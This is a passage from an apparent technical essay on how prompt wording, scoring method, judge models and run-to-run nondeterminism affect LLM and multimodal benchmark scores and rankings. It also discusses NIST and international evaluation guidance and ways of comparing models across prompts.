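| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Comparing the first column with the last would exaggerate the improvement, because adding stronger models makes part of the ranking easy to preserve. With four models and no ties, the correlation is 1 − Σd²/10, where d is the number of places each model moves. Swapping two neighbours gives 0.8, and swapping both the top pair and the bottom pair gives 0.6. An average of 0.50 on GPQA therefore means rankings still changed substantially between templates.

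On MATH, the average correlation was 0.96 whether a judge or a program scored the answers, so a well-designed scoring program can be as stable as a judge.

For multiple choice, changing the scoring method also changed how the model answered. Log-likelihood scoring forces an immediate choice, while the judge reads a free-form response. Five of the 12 templates also have the model write words such as "I have chosen option" before the label. If the scorer compared labels at the first token, it used the wrong position for those templates. This may help explain how a model that scored about 90% with the judge could fall to 25% with log-likelihood scoring, which is chance level for four options.

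A stable judge could still be wrong, so Hua and colleagues had three students mark one model's responses to a sample of 50 questions per benchmark, under all 12 templates. The judge's agreement with the students' majority verdict (Cohen's kappa) was at least 0.97 on the multiple-choice benchmarks and SimpleQA, 0.86 on MATH and 0.67 on NarrativeQA. The students also agreed less with one another on NarrativeQA.

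The same sample shows that many answers really change. On GPQA, Gemma-2 was right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12 on only 52% of the questions. The figure was 86% on ARC-Challenge and 80% on OpenbookQA. With 50 questions, the GPQA figure has a standard error of about 7 points, but the share of inconsistent questions would be large at either end of that range. People marked these responses, so a rigid scoring program can't explain the inconsistency. Some of it may be random variation, though the researchers tried to prevent that by always taking the most likely token.

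Hua and colleagues are therefore right that poor scoring can greatly exaggerate changes in average accuracy. But their conclusion that prompts have minimal effect on correctness is too strong for GPQA, where gains on some questions can cancel losses on others in the average.

### Which multimodal results the objection reaches

The objection applies most clearly to Rosenthal and colleagues' experiment with option formats, because a more flexible scorer might have recovered many responses that failed exact matching. It doesn't explain LLaVA-OneVision's losses with Roman numerals, where almost every response was a valid label.

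Extraction error is a less convincing explanation for the score changes in *Promptception*. Ismithdeen and colleagues used a second model to extract the answer when a response had no clear letter, and they checked by hand how often the extracted letter matched the one a person would infer. On MMStar, the two matched 99.7% of the time for InternVL2.5-38B and 99.3% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's score there rose from 53.5% with the baseline prompt to 62.3% with the last-line prompt. An extraction error of 0.7% can't account for a rise of 8.8 points if the error was similar for both prompts.

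That condition matters because the researchers give only one error rate per model, and the errors could be concentrated in a few prompts. The check also left out InternVL2.5-1B, which sometimes copied a placeholder instead of naming an option. Its low scores on the prompts where this happened are better evidence of trouble following the answer format than of trouble understanding images.

Paruchuri and colleagues scored four of the five kinds of reordering in FACET-PROBE with fixed rules instead of a judge. For answer options and images, a flip means that the model chose different content, regardless of its letter. For passages and ranked documents, the scoring program compares short written answers after some normalisation. These rules always treat the same text the same way, but they can still count "50 years" and "fifty years" as different answers. Hua and colleagues' objection could therefore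 explain some of the flips for passages and documents, but it has little force for options and images.

### Variation from the judge

Replacing a rigid scorer with a judge adds another model, which has its own prompt. Hua and colleagues tested a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, on ARC-Challenge and found nearly the same average accuracies as with their Gemini judge. But Gemini 2.0 Flash appeared more sensitive to the prompt with the Gemini judge. The standard deviation of its scores across templates was 0.020, compared with 0.005 with the GPT judge.

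Rewording the judge's instructions can also change its verdicts. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items. Each judge saw an item with two equivalent instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and received each instruction twice. A judge's agreement with itself was lower across the two wordings than on a repeated instruction, by an average of 5.7 percentage points for judging facts and 18.1 points for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5.

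A judge's choice between two answers can also be unstable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two equivalent judge prompts led to different majority verdicts in 5 of 20 cases. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts. Repeating the judge's instructions unchanged altered the win, tie or loss on 21.2% of prompts but moved the overall score by only about one point, because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out.

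A more repeatable judge isn't necessarily more accurate. When Yorke asked GPT-4.1 for the verdict without reasoning, repeating the judgment changed only 5.6% of outcomes, but 41.6% of outcomes differed from those under the original instructions. The shorter instructions led the judge to call many more ties.

Checking a response against a known answer is usually easier than these tasks. In *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark on long documents, every judge tested agreed with people on more than 96% of 150 answers. Judges can still fail at this task by relying on their own knowledge instead of the answer provided, and *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines this problem. Agreement was lower on the mixed text and images in FACET-PROBE, where the judge had to decide whether six responses were equivalent. Kappa between judges from different companies ranged from 0.59 to 0.81, depending on which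 company's models had written the responses.

None of these experiments measures how rewording the instructions affects a judge that matches multimodal answers to a known solution. An evaluator can measure this by having the judge score the same saved responses under two equivalent instructions, running each version more than once. Any disagreement between the scores comes from the judge, because the tested model's responses stay fixed.

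### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical outputs

Even at temperature 0, the calculation used to choose a model's next token can vary slightly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

The order of additions can change because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a different batch size can make the software group its additions differently. The same batch may give the same result every time, but users can't control which other requests share their batch. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny numerical difference can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the response then builds on a different token.

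Hardware and batch size can also change a model's output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, and found that outputs varied even when the model always took the most likely token. Using 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones greatly reduced the variation. The variation can be large for models that write long chains of reasoning. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites an accuracy difference of up to 9% on AIME 2024, or roughly three of the 30 problems in this mathematics competition.

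Random variation usually affects scores less on larger benchmarks. If a share f of n items switch between right and wrong on a rerun, independently and with either direction equally likely, the change in the score has a standard deviation of about √(f/n). When a fifth of the items switch, the standard deviation is about 1.2 points on MMStar's 1,500 questions and 4.5 points on 100 videos.

In *Promptception*, Ismithdeen and colleagues assumed that temperature 0 would make the proprietary models' outputs repeatable. If it didn't, variation between runs could explain differences of a few points on the 100 MVBench videos, but GPT-4o's 8.8-point gain on MMStar is far too large to be explained this way. For the open models, the researchers ran MMStar three times and found a standard deviation below 0.3 points.

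### The same-order control

Flip rates need a stricter check, because random changes on different items add up instead of cancelling. Paruchuri and colleagues therefore gave the model each item six times in its original order and calculated the flip rate of these identical prompts. They subtracted this from the flip rate across six different orders:

effect of order = flip rate when reordered − flip rate when repeated

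Both rates come from six runs, so they are comparable. Here are the results for MedFrameQA, where the images change places, and MedXpertQA, where passages of evidence do:

| Dataset | Model | Reordered | Repeated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedFrameQA | Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| MedFrameQA | Gemini-Flash 3 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| MedXpertQA | Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
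| MedXpertQA | Gemini-Flash 3 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

On MedFrameQA, Flash changes its answer more often than Pro when the images are reordered, but much of this may be random variation. Once that variation is subtracted, the estimated effect of image order is larger for Pro, even though the raw rates suggest that Pro is less sensitive to order.

The evidence for that reversal is weak. The MedFrameQA results cover 195 items, so the differences are about 14 items for Pro and eight for Flash. If the reordered and repeated runs were independent, the standard errors would be about 2.5 points for Pro and 3.3 for Flash. Pro's effect is fairly clear, but Flash's could be zero, and the two effects could easily be equal.

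Subtracting the rate of random flips also becomes less reliable as that rate rises, because an item that already flips on identical prompts can't be counted again when its order changes. If random variation flips a share s of items and order would independently flip a share o, the combined rate is s + o − so. Subtracting s leaves o(1 − s), which is close to o when s is 0.03 but only 0.4o when s is 0.6.

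*JudgeSense* reports that one version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, used as a judge, gave the same coherence rating 62.8% of the time when the prompt's wording changed and 63.0% when it stayed the same. Because the judge changed 37% of its ratings on identical prompts, the 0.2-point difference doesn't show that the judge is insensitive to wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret such differences for judges that repeat their own ratings less than 90% of the time on identical prompts.

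The control in FACET-PROBE covers only the two Gemini models. Claude and ChatGPT may need it more, because their reasoning services rejected the temperature setting, so Paruchuri and colleagues left it out. In a separate check with three calls per order, repeated calls gave different answers in 6% of cases for Claude Opus 4.7 and 29% for ChatGPT 5.5. Taking a majority vote over the three calls changed each proprietary model's flip rate by no more than four points, which suggests random variation isn't the main cause of their flips. The vote doesn't show how much of each model's flip rate comes from order.

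### An order of work

Evaluators should check the saved responses first, since they can find many problems there without running the model again. Suppose a model scores 78% with one prompt and 66% with another on the same 1,000 questions.

1. **Read the raw outputs.** Take a random sample from both prompts and add items whose mark changed. Look for refusals, copied placeholders, responses that stop before the answer, and correct answers in an unexpected form.
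2. **Check coverage for each prompt.** If it is 99% with the first prompt and 90% with the second, part of the 12-point gap may come from answer extraction. For log-likelihood scoring, check the option mass instead.
3. **Rescore the same responses.** Use a second method and compare a sample of its marks with a person's. If the scores become 78% and 73%, the original scorer accounted for seven of the 12 points. Keep the strict score as well if the model's eventual users need an exact format.
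4. **Rerun both prompts unchanged.** If 4% of items switch between right and wrong, the formula above gives random variation of about 0.6 points, much less than the remaining five. For flip rates, use as many identical repeats as there are different prompts.
5. **Attribute the remainder to the prompt.** In this example, the estimate is about five points, provided that both prompts set the same task.

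## Why models are not tested with one agreed prompt

The main benchmarks differ on whether every model gets the same prompt, though that is an obvious way to keep prompt differences from affecting a comparison. MMBench gives every model one prompt, MMMU uses the developers' recommended prompts, and MMMU-Pro reports the better of two results. Rosenthal and colleagues tuned their instruction for each dataset to reduce invalid answers. Part of the difficulty is technical, because two models given the same text can still receive different inputs.

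### The same text as different inputs

Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed layout, called a chat template, with special markers for the start of the user's turn and the start of the reply. Templates differ between model families, and some add a default system message before the user's first words. In a multimodal model, the template also determines where the image goes. Two models that receive the apples question from the same file therefore process different sequences of tokens. Removing the templates would make the sequences more alike, but neither model would then receive the layout used in its training.

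*Measured or Real?* (2026) takes the usual approach of giving every model the same text inside that model's own chat template. It compares 15 open text-only models, with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, on 2,365 science questions. Every model gets each question in 16 versions, which combine four wordings with four option orders. The paper concludes that a ranking of models must include its prompt setting.

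The paper's log-likelihood scoring removes another difference between models, because the score doesn't depend on how a model would have phrased its reply. Rosenthal and colleagues note that this method is common for text-only models but not for multimodal ones. If a provider doesn't reveal a model's probabilities, evaluators have to use its written reply, so the requested answer format matters again.

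Training can also make a model familiar with a particular instruction. LLaVA-1.5 was trained on multiple-choice questions that ended with an instruction to answer directly with the option's letter. Ismithdeen and colleagues' baseline prompt uses almost the same wording, so it isn't neutral between a model trained on that instruction and one that wasn't.

Images raise a similar problem because models process them at different resolutions. An evaluator could shrink every image to make the inputs more equal, but this would remove an advantage that users of high-resolution models get in practice.

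With video, the evaluator also has to decide how many frames each model receives. Suppose a ten-minute recording includes someone falling for two seconds. A model that receives 32 evenly spaced frames gets one about every 19 seconds, so the chance that any of them shows the fall is roughly 11%. A model that receives one frame per second will get a frame of the fall, but has to process 600 frames. If the evaluator limits both to 32 frames, the comparison no longer shows which model handles long videos better.

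### Settings that do not correspond

FACET-PROBE, the study of order sensitivity, shows how much can differ even when researchers try to keep the prompt the same. Paruchuri and colleagues gave 18 models a common family of prompts, attempted the same items with all of them, and saved the retrieved evidence so that each model got it word for word. They still used adapters for individual models and chose different settings for different providers:

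| Setting | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | not accepted | not accepted | 0 | always the most likely token |
| Reasoning | budget of 8,192 tokens | "medium" effort | budget of 8,192 tokens | – |
| Output limit, in tokens | 8,192 | 8,192 | 24,576 | 512, or 2,048 with written reasoning |

A reasoning budget of 8,192 tokens has no exact equivalent in a setting such as "medium". Paruchuri and colleagues chose the closest equivalents they could find and warn that the reasoning setting means different things at different providers. Even the same token budget may result in different amounts of reasoning, because models can split text into tokens differently and may not use the whole budget.

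The choice of equivalent could affect the ranking, because the mean flip rates of Gemini-Pro 3.1, Claude Opus 4.7 and ChatGPT 5.5 differ by only six points. A larger reasoning budget made Gemini-Pro steadier on medical questions but not on MMLU-Pro, so the effect on the overall means is hard to predict.

The open models also ran at different numerical precision. The researchers compressed all the InternVL3.5 models to 4 bits per parameter, but ran Qwen3.5 models of up to nine billion parameters at 16 bits. The mean flip rate is 36% for Qwen3.5-9B and 40% for InternVL3.5-8B. Compression might explain some of that gap or none of it, and testing both models with the same prompt wouldn't show which.

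Proprietary models may also come with different tools and safeguards depending on how an evaluator accesses them. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) finds that benchmark results vary with the interface and with access to web search. Models often answered a prompt in one setting but refused it in another, and the grounding of their citations also differed between interfaces. Average accuracy didn't fully capture these differences. Evaluators therefore need to report the whole system they tested, including the interface, and not just the model and prompt.

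### Prompts inside the toolkits

Many evaluators never write a prompt. They use an open-source toolkit such as VLMEvalKit or lmms-eval, which downloads the benchmark, builds the prompts, runs the model and scores the responses. Both toolkits have default prompts for their benchmarks but allow different ones for particular models.

In VLMEvalKit, the code for a model can specify that the model has its own prompt for certain benchmarks. The toolkit then uses that prompt and ignores the default. In the 2024 version of the code, the English multiple-choice questions of MMBench ended as follows:

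| Model | Last line of the prompt |
|---|---|
| Models that use the default | "Please select the correct answer from the options above." |
| LLaVA-1.5 | "Answer with the option's letter from the given choices directly." |

The default prompt lets a model explain its choice, while the LLaVA version asks for only a letter. A similar difference changed GPT-4o's MMMU-Pro score by more than ten points in Ismithdeen and colleagues' experiment. The exception is reasonable here because it gives LLaVA-1.5 the instruction it was trained with.

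In lmms-eval, a benchmark's configuration file can set a default opening and ending for the prompt, and different ones for specific models. The same command can therefore produce differently worded prompts for two models.

A table of results from one toolkit may therefore compare models on different prompts. Model-specific prompts can also favour models whose developers contributed a good one, while a less popular model gets the default. To know how the models were prompted, readers need the toolkit's version as well as its name and, preferably, the full prompt that each model received for at least one item.

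### Which published scores can be compared

Developers' tables often put a new model's scores next to those of its rivals. Whether two numbers in such a table are comparable depends on how each was produced. Here is a hypothetical set of MMMU-Pro results for two models:

| Model | Score | Prompt | Tools | Reasoning effort | Runs | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | published | none | high | 4 | developer of A |
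| A | 86% | published | code and image cropping | high | 4 | developer of A |
| B | 81% | not published | not stated | maximum | not stated | developer of B |
| B | 77% | same as for A | none | high | 4 | developer of A |

The scores of 82% and 86% come from the same model and prompt, so the four-point difference estimates what the tools add. A good starting point for comparing the models is 82% and 77%, because the same tester used the same prompt for both and gave neither any tools. The result still applies only to that prompt, which model A's developer chose, and "high" may mean more reasoning for one model than for the other.

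The 86% and the 81% are weak evidence of which model is better, because model A had tools, model B may not have, and the prompts may differ. But these are each model's best results, so they are the most likely to appear side by side in an announcement.

Model B scored 81% when its own developer tested it and 77% when a rival developer did, so it matters who does the testing. The rival may have used an unsuitable prompt or lower reasoning effort, or model B's developer may have tried many prompts and reported the best result. Random variation is a less likely explanation, because a score near 80% on MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions has a standard error of about one point, and both tests used the same questions.

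MMMU-Pro reports the higher of two scores for each model, which is at least consistent because every model gets the same two chances. But a developer who reports only a step-by-step score has followed a different rule, even if their prompt has the same wording as the benchmark's.

### What NIST's draft guidance asks

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, released AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance on benchmark evaluations, in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run evaluations and report results. It is mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems. NIST took comments until March 31.

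According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft's principles for designing an evaluation include comparability, external validity (how well the test reflects real use), cost control and performance optimisation. These principles can conflict, because the prompt that gets the best performance from one model may not be the one its users would write or the one other models received.

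The draft discusses prompt sensitivity and sensitivity analyses, in which an evaluator changes a setting to see how much the result moves. It also notes that a statistical analysis may not account for prompt format, even though different formats "may introduce random or systematic variations". An ordinary confidence interval can show how much a score would vary with another sample of questions, but not how much it would vary with another prompt, unless the evaluator tested one.

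The researchers at Princeton University want the guidance to go further. They recommend that evaluators routinely run each task several times, test equivalent rewordings, and report the results. Their evidence comes from more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models, with five runs per task. The models acted as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. They often coped well with technical faults, such as a service timing out, but remained vulnerable to small changes in the wording of instructions.

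They also found that reliability had improved only marginally between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily. Stronger models were much steadier in FACET-PROBE, but it measures only whether answers change when the material changes order. The Princeton measure combines consistency and robustness with how well an agent predicts its own failures. A model could improve on FACET-PROBE's measure and still be overconfident.

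NIST doesn't appear to have finalised AI 800-2 by early December 2026. The international guidance published in July still links to the initial draft, and NIST's recent news list has no entry for a final version. The list is weak evidence, though, since it has no recognisable entry for the January draft either.

### What the international guidance asks

The July guidance comes from a network of government institutes and other public bodies, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes it as the network's first best practice document. The guidance builds on NIST's draft and is for outside organisations that test models with existing benchmarks.

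*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators always score outputs in a comparable way, with the same criteria and graders for every model. How strictly they should standardise the prompts and settings that generate those outputs depends on the purpose of the evaluation. If the purpose is to find out what a model can do, evaluators learn little from a prompt that works badly for that model.

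The distinction is useful, but identical scoring isn't always fair. When Rosenthal and colleagues applied the same exact-match rule to every model, LLaVA-1.5 and Phi-3.5 got no credit with numeric labels. A common scorer has to accept a correct answer in any form, unless the evaluation is meant to test the form. The network recommends checking automatic scores against human judgement on a representative sample, which works best if the sample includes responses from every model and every prompt.

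The guidance is less clear about when to hold the prompt constant. Its example is an evaluation of whether a specific prompt works better for a specific model, but an evaluator would have to try more than one prompt to find out. A clearer example would be a company that plans to send the same prompt to whichever model it buys.

The network asks evaluators to choose a reasoning effort setting that suits the purpose and to report it. It doesn't say how to match one provider's setting with another's, or how much work an evaluator should put into finding a good prompt for each model. An evaluator who spends a week on one model and an hour on another could easily favour the first. The network's list of settings also leaves out image resolution and the choice of video frames, since the document is about language models in general.

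A fixed prompt can hide problems with how a model is being run. A provider may serve the model in a compressed form, or an evaluator may set up the chat template incorrectly, and the model can then give worse answers without any obvious error. To catch this, the network advises comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large discrepancies.

As written, that check would miss most faults. It uses the exploratory set, for which the guidance suggests only two to five items. With five items and a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is:

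√(0.7 × 0.3 / 5) ≈ 0.20

On five items, a model that should score 70% could easily get three or all five right, so the evaluator wouldn't notice a ten-point loss. A few hundred items from the data used to choose the prompt would be much more informative. With 300 items, the standard error is about 2.6 points. Even then, if the developer hasn't published its prompt, the evaluator can't easily tell whether a discrepancy comes from a faulty template or a different instruction.

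### A fixed prompt at NIST

NIST also has a testing programme in which it sets the prompt itself. In AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), organisations submit models and NIST runs them on data that the developers can't see. The programme began with three tests that combine images and text, which NIST's *AITE Overview* lists with their sizes:

| Test | Number of trials | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
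| Quantum dot control | 641 | Estimate the probabilities of no dot, a single dot and a double dot |
| Human genome variant curation | 10,000 | Assess a picture of genetic data |
| Public safety events | 3,000 | Decide whether three video frames show evidence of an event |

At least two test plans use a fixed prompt. NIST's *Quantum Dot Control* (2026) specifies one image and "a fixed prompt" as the input, and NIST's *Public Safety Visual Event Recognition* (2026) specifies three images and a fixed prompt. Neither plan gives the prompt's wording or explains how it fits into a model's chat template.

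The public safety test avoids the frame-sampling problem by giving every model the same three frames. If a video contains an event, the frames show its start, middle and end. This makes the inputs more comparable, but someone has already found the event before the model is tested. The test can therefore show whether a model recognises an emergency in well-chosen frames, but not whether it would detect one in hours of footage.

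Its scoring rule shows how much can depend on the prompt. The normalised cost, where lower is better, is:

cost = P(miss) + β × P(false alarm)

P(miss) is the share of real events that the model fails to report, and P(false alarm) is the share of harmless scenes that it reports as events. The plan makes a false alarm 20 times as costly as a miss and assumes that 1% of scenes contain an event. This gives:

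β = (20 / 1) × (0.99 / 0.01) = 1,980

A model that always answers "no" misses every event but raises no false alarms, so its cost is 1. Since there are at most 3,000 harmless scenes in the test, each false alarm adds at least 1,980 / 3,000 = 0.66. Two false alarms are therefore enough to make a model worse than one that always answers "no", even if it catches every event.

If a false report is 20 times as bad as a missed event, a model should report an event only when it is more than about 95% sure, because the expected harm from the two mistakes is equal at 20/21. A prompt that only asks whether there is "evidence" of an event would encourage a "yes" at a much lower certainty. Unless the fixed prompt explains how bad each mistake is, the test will partly measure how cautious a model happens to be. A developer who could write the prompt would probably tell the model to answer "yes" only when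 it is nearly certain.

AITE can't yet show how a fixed prompt affects a ranking. In July 2026 it had results from only one model, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map*. NIST plans a public leaderboard with measures of uncertainty and, eventually, hundreds of tests. It cautions in its *FAQs* that results on the current small set of tasks shouldn't be expected to carry over to new ones.

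### The case for a common prompt and the case against it

A common prompt makes an evaluation cheaper and easier to repeat, and it leaves less room for selective reporting. Feng and colleagues showed how an evaluator could search for a marker style that hurts a particular model's performance, and an evaluator could do the same with wording. If the prompt is published before testing, nobody can choose it based on the results. Some users will also send every model the same request, so they need to know how each model responds to it.

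The choice of prompt can determine which model ranks higher. InternVL2.5-38B and GPT-4o swapped places on MMMU-Pro when one reasonable instruction replaced another. A committee that chose either instruction would have produced a repeatable result, but giving both models the same words would not have justified the ranking.

An agreed prompt might also become less neutral over time. The network warns that systems trained on a benchmark's contents or formats may score higher than they would on unseen data. If every important benchmark used the same instruction and option format, developers would have a strong reason to train on them. Models trained this way would gain an advantage, but the training might not help users who phrase their questions differently. Keeping the prompt secret would reduce this problem but stop outsiders from checking whether the prompt was suitable.

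Even evaluators who only want to track models during training struggle to find one set-up that works everywhere. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, studied eight evaluation choices, such as how to pose the task and how many worked examples to include. They tested 29 text-only base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions, on 80 tasks in four languages. Of these models, 26 had two billion parameters and three were larger.

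The researchers judged each set-up by the scores it produced during training. In a good set-up, scores should rise steadily, differ from random guessing and rank the models consistently from one checkpoint to the next. Using several prompts helped consistently, but the best way to pose the task depended on model size. These criteria show whether a set-up gives a clear signal, not whether it is fair to different developers' models. Still, the results give reason to doubt that one format would suit both small and large multimodal models, and they favour agreeing on a set of prompts rather than a single one.

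Agreeing on what evaluators should record is easier. The network asks them to keep every input and output, along with the model version, provider, code version, prompt templates, and generation and scoring settings. Developers could publish the same details for each score in a release table without adopting anyone else's prompt. A rival or an outside evaluator could then run the missing comparisons, such as testing two models with each other's prompts.

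## Whether to compare models on the same prompt, their best prompts or an average

An evaluator who has tried several prompts on two models still has to decide which scores to compare. Suppose models X and Y answer the same questions with five equivalent prompts, with these hypothetical accuracies in percent:

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
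| X | 70 | 69 | 71 | 70 | 70 |
| Y | 74 | 73 | 66 | 60 | 72 |

Let s(m, p) be the score of model m with prompt p, and K the number of prompts. Four rules reduce each row of the table to one number:

| Rule | Formula | Question it answers | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prompt | s(m, p₁) | Which model does better with this particular prompt? | 70 | 74 |
| Best prompt | max_p s(m, p) | Which does better once someone has found a good prompt for each? | 71 | 74 |
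| Average | (1/K) Σ_p s(m, p) | Which does better with a prompt picked at random from the set? | 70 | 69 |
| Worst case | min_p s(m, p) | Which does better with the prompt that suits it least? | 69 | 60 |

Model Y scores higher than X on prompt 1 and when each model uses its best prompt, while X scores higher on the average and in the worst case. X leads on the average only because of prompt 4. Without that prompt, Y would average 71.25 and X 70, so an evaluator who reports the average needs a good reason for including prompt 4.

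Real models also change places from one rule to another. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) took a set of varied requests to chatbots and produced ten paraphrases of each. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each model's responses with its own. These are the win rates of two of the seven models, in percent:

| Model | Original wording | Best wording | Average | Worst wording |
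|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 32.2 | 54.9 | 29.2 | 9.4 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 29.6 | 62.4 | 31.0 | 8.7 |

Llama leads with the original wording and in the worst case, and Gemma leads on the other two measures. The worst-case difference is under a point and could be due to chance.

Cao and colleagues' worst case is stricter than the one defined above. They take the lowest result for each request and then average over the requests:

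worst case per item = (1/N) Σᵢ min_p y(m, i, p)

Here y(m, i, p) is the model's result on item i with prompt p, and N is the number of items. Model X gets at least 69% with every prompt, but it might get different items wrong each time, so the share it gets right with all five prompts could be much lower. It could even be zero, because X's error rates on the five prompts add up to 150%. Circular evaluation applies this stricter rule to different option orders instead of different wordings.

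The best-wording column also works item by item, so it describes a user who somehow finds the right wording for every single request.

### The argument for each model's best prompt

Xie and colleagues argue that a model's true capability is its performance with the optimal prompt, which must be a slight modification of the original that keeps the meaning of the task. An unsuitable prompt can hide what a model can do. For example, LLaVA-1.5 always answered "Yes" on the picture-similarity task because of the prompt. Models also respond best to different wordings, so a shared prompt will favour some of them. Users refine their prompts to get the responses they want, so a score with an unsuitable prompt underestimates what they would get in practice.

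To put this into practice, the researchers ran an automatic search for a better prompt for each model on 83 tasks from MMT-Bench:

| Model | Original prompts | Customised prompts | Tasks improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 55.2 | 57.3 | 21 |
| Mini-InternVL-4B | 54.6 | 56.9 | 16 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.4 | 32 |

The ranking stayed the same, but DeepSeek-VL's lead over LLaVA-1.5 shrank from 4.8 points to 2.9. Prompts customised for Mini-InternVL lowered the scores of the other two models, which supports the claim that models need different prompts.

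The claim about users is harder to defend. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) reports that users refined their work over several exchanges in 85.7% of 9,830 conversations with Claude. But the sample included only conversations with several exchanges, so the share among all conversations is probably lower. Refining work, for example by asking for a shorter draft, is also very different from testing many wordings of a prompt to find the most accurate one.

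Users may even be putting less effort into their wording. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The share that explicitly named the requested action fell by 14.9 percentage points, and users wrote more fragments. Part of this change may come from follow-up messages, which need less explanation and rose from 54% to 58% of the sample. Users may also have learned that newer models understand short requests. The results give no sign that ordinary users are moving towards optimal prompts.

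Most people also lack the means to search for a model's best prompt. *Conversational User-AI Intervention* (2025) notes that most chatbot users are laypeople who may have little intuition for effective prompts. Cao and colleagues add that an automatic search often needs many questions with known answers, while a user may have only one question and not know its answer.

### Companies that tune their prompts

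The argument fits companies better, because a company building a product can write and test one prompt template, then use it for every request. *Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes model-centric evaluation, which gives every model the same prompt, from application-centric evaluation, which treats the prompt as something the developer can improve.

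They ranked five models on three public datasets and five internal business datasets, before and after tuning the instructions for each model. The correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse) averaged 0.23, which means that roughly four in ten pairs of models changed order. The correlation was −0.40 on questions that asked the model to act as a product consultant, and 0.95 for sorting users' requests into three categories, a task on which the models already did well. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an open model with eight billion parameters came first after tuning.

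These results are a good reason to tune prompts before choosing a model for a product. They are a less reliable measure of how much rankings change, because the researchers ran each search only once and some models may have had similar scores. The researchers also didn't test any reasoning models.

### Unequal effort and added information

A model's best score depends on how many prompts someone has tried. Suppose two models are equally good, and each model's scores across prompts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of two points. The best of five prompts will be about 2.3 points above the average, and the best of 50 about 4.5 points above it. A developer who tries 50 prompts for its own model and five for a rival's would give its own model an advantage of about two points.

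Giving each model the same search budget doesn't guarantee that the search will work equally well for all of them. When Sadjoli and colleagues let a search choose worked examples as well as instructions, it failed to produce a new prompt for one of the models on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. That model might have needed a different search method to reach its best score.

A search can also find a prompt that supplies part of the answer. Xie and colleagues' search normally examines why a model's answers were wrong. When they removed this step on a task about abnormal behaviour, the search produced a prompt that defined option A as normal and option B as abnormal, even though the benchmark shuffles the options. The prompt raised the score, but they consider the higher score misleading. Without limits on what a prompt may add, a search would also favour the classroom rubric that contained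 the rule behind the correct ratings.

Separate tuning may not always be necessary. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, tested six models on seven text benchmarks. Average accuracy was 60.5% with the usual prompt, 66.2% with a shared step-by-step prompt and 66.3% with more advanced methods that search for a prompt for each model. These were the averages of the two leading models:

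| Prompt | o3 Mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual shared prompt | 70.9 | 64.8 | 6.1 |
| Shared step-by-step prompt | 72.7 | 69.4 | 3.3 |
| Best result for each model | 73.2 | 69.8 | 3.4 |

Comparing models on a good shared prompt gave almost the same result here as comparing each on its best prompt. Multimodal models may differ more in which prompts work well for them. In Ismithdeen and colleagues' experiment, the last-line prompt greatly raised GPT-4o's MMMU-Pro score but slightly lowered InternVL2.5-38B's.

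### Different measures for different users

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) argue that evaluators should test several prompts and choose a measure that suits the purpose. They tested 20 text-only models on 39 tasks and collected about 5,000 paraphrased instructions. On 15 of 25 tasks, at least two paraphrases produced largely opposite rankings of the models. The model T0pp came first with one paraphrase and ninth with another.

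They recommend the best-prompt score for developers who will use a model in one application with a fixed template. For developers who are presenting a new language model, they recommend the average, which shows how well it copes with different wordings. For a platform that offers many tasks, they propose a combined score:

combined score = max × (1 − (max − average))

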